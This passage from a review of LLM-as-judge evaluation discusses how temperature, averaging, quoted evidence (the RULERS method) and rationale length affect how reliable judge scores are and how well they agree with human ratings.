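### Temperature and averaging

At temperature 0, nearly any judge will give a text the same scores each time, as Sunkavalli's cheaper judges did when they gave only numbers. But if the judge writes a reason first, it bases every score on that one explanation, which may not be a good one.

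Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the SummEval summaries at a range of temperatures, either giving only a number or reasoning first. At each temperature, they averaged ten answers and measured the correlation with the experts' ratings. When the model gave only a number, the correlation fell steadily as the temperature rose. When it reasoned first, the correlation rose sharply up to a temperature of about 0.5 and then levelled off or fell. Even at the best temperature for reasoning first, the average of ten answers correlated less well with the experts' ratings than a single answer without reasoning at temperature 0.

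Stureborg and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures produce more varied explanations, whose errors partly cancel out. If each answer has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two answers correlate at r, the average of n answers has an error variance of

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

At temperature 0, the ten explanations are practically identical, so the correlation r between the errors in their scores is close to 1 and averaging the scores achieves almost nothing. If a higher temperature lowers r to 0.5, averaging ten scores removes 45% of the error variance. But a higher temperature also makes each score less accurate, which would explain why the benefit stops growing.

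The advice to use temperature 0 for bare numbers is less well supported. In Yamauchi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, averaging five sampled scores improved agreement with people about equally with and without feedback. A developer who can afford several calls should therefore consider averaging in either format, and should certainly average if the judge writes its reason first.

### Quoted evidence

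A judge that must quote the text has less freedom to write a vague reason. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a scoring method called RULERS. A model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. For each item, the judge decides whether the feature is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. Software checks the evidence against the text and converts the decisions into scores for each quality. A statistical correction fitted to 200 human-scored texts then produces the final score.

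The researchers also tested RULERS without the evidence and the checks on it, using GPT-4o-mini. The table gives weighted kappa with human scores. The standard errors in brackets estimate how much kappa would vary from one sample of texts to another.

| Texts | With evidence | Without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.708 (0.006) | 0.683 (0.041) |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.398 (0.031) | 0.374 (0.026) |
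| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.529 (0.020) | 0.509 (0.022) |
| Texts written from structured data (WebNLG) | 0.614 (0.029) | 0.561 (0.032) |

None of the four differences is convincing by itself, but they all favour evidence. Both versions scored the same kinds of text, so some of the error probably cancels out, and evidence likely has a small real benefit.

The standard error for the argumentative essays is much larger without evidence, more likely because the test sample was smaller than because evidence makes the scores more stable. In the main comparison on these essays, every method had a standard error below 0.01, even those that agreed with people far less well. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a test with about one-fiftieth as many essays should have a standard error about seven times as large. On the other three datasets, the standard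 errors with and without evidence are similar.

The experiment also can't show whether a quotation works better than a freely written sentence, because both versions kept the checklist and neither asked the judge for such a sentence. Quotations have a clearer advantage in that readers can check them. Nearly a third of the explanations StableBeluga wrote for its story ratings pointed to nothing in the story, and requiring a quotation would expose that fault.

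### The length of the reason

No published study seems to have varied only the length of a judge's own rationale. In a simple experiment, a judge could score the same hundred reports five times with no rationale, five times with one sentence and five times with a paragraph. A researcher could then compare how repeatable the scores are under each condition and how closely they agree with people's scores.

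*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) has the closest design, but it studies risky choices, not scoring. Models made these choices with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a full mathematical one. Conversational models often chose less rationally when they gave the mathematical explanation than when they wrote one sentence. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, gave much the same answers in all three formats. Two other reasoning models gave significantly different answers when they had to explain the mathematics, but not when they wrote one sentence.

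Two other studies give little reason to think that extra length helps much. In *JudgeLRM* (2025), small models trained to judge answers gave results about 3% worse when the training also rewarded reasoning of more than 120 tokens. In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, where raters read arguments for or against an answer, the length of an argument had almost no relation to how far the ratings moved.

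Feng and colleagues also tested a much longer form of reasoning, in which three copies of a model debated each comparison. On the hard set, Qwen3-4B's instability was about 39% with or without an explanation and 65% after a debate. Qwen3-30B's was 65% with no explanation, 41% with one and 52% after a debate. A debate differs from a long rationale in more than length, but in both, an early error may carry through to the verdict. In one debate transcript, the first speaker wrongly stated that the Chicxulub asteroid impact produced no tektites, a kind of natural glass. The others accepted this, and the debate ended with the wrong verdict.

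Longer private reasoning doesn't reliably help either. More reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b's comparisons more consistent, but Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing effort changed neither the accuracy nor the leniency of judges deciding whether answers were correct.
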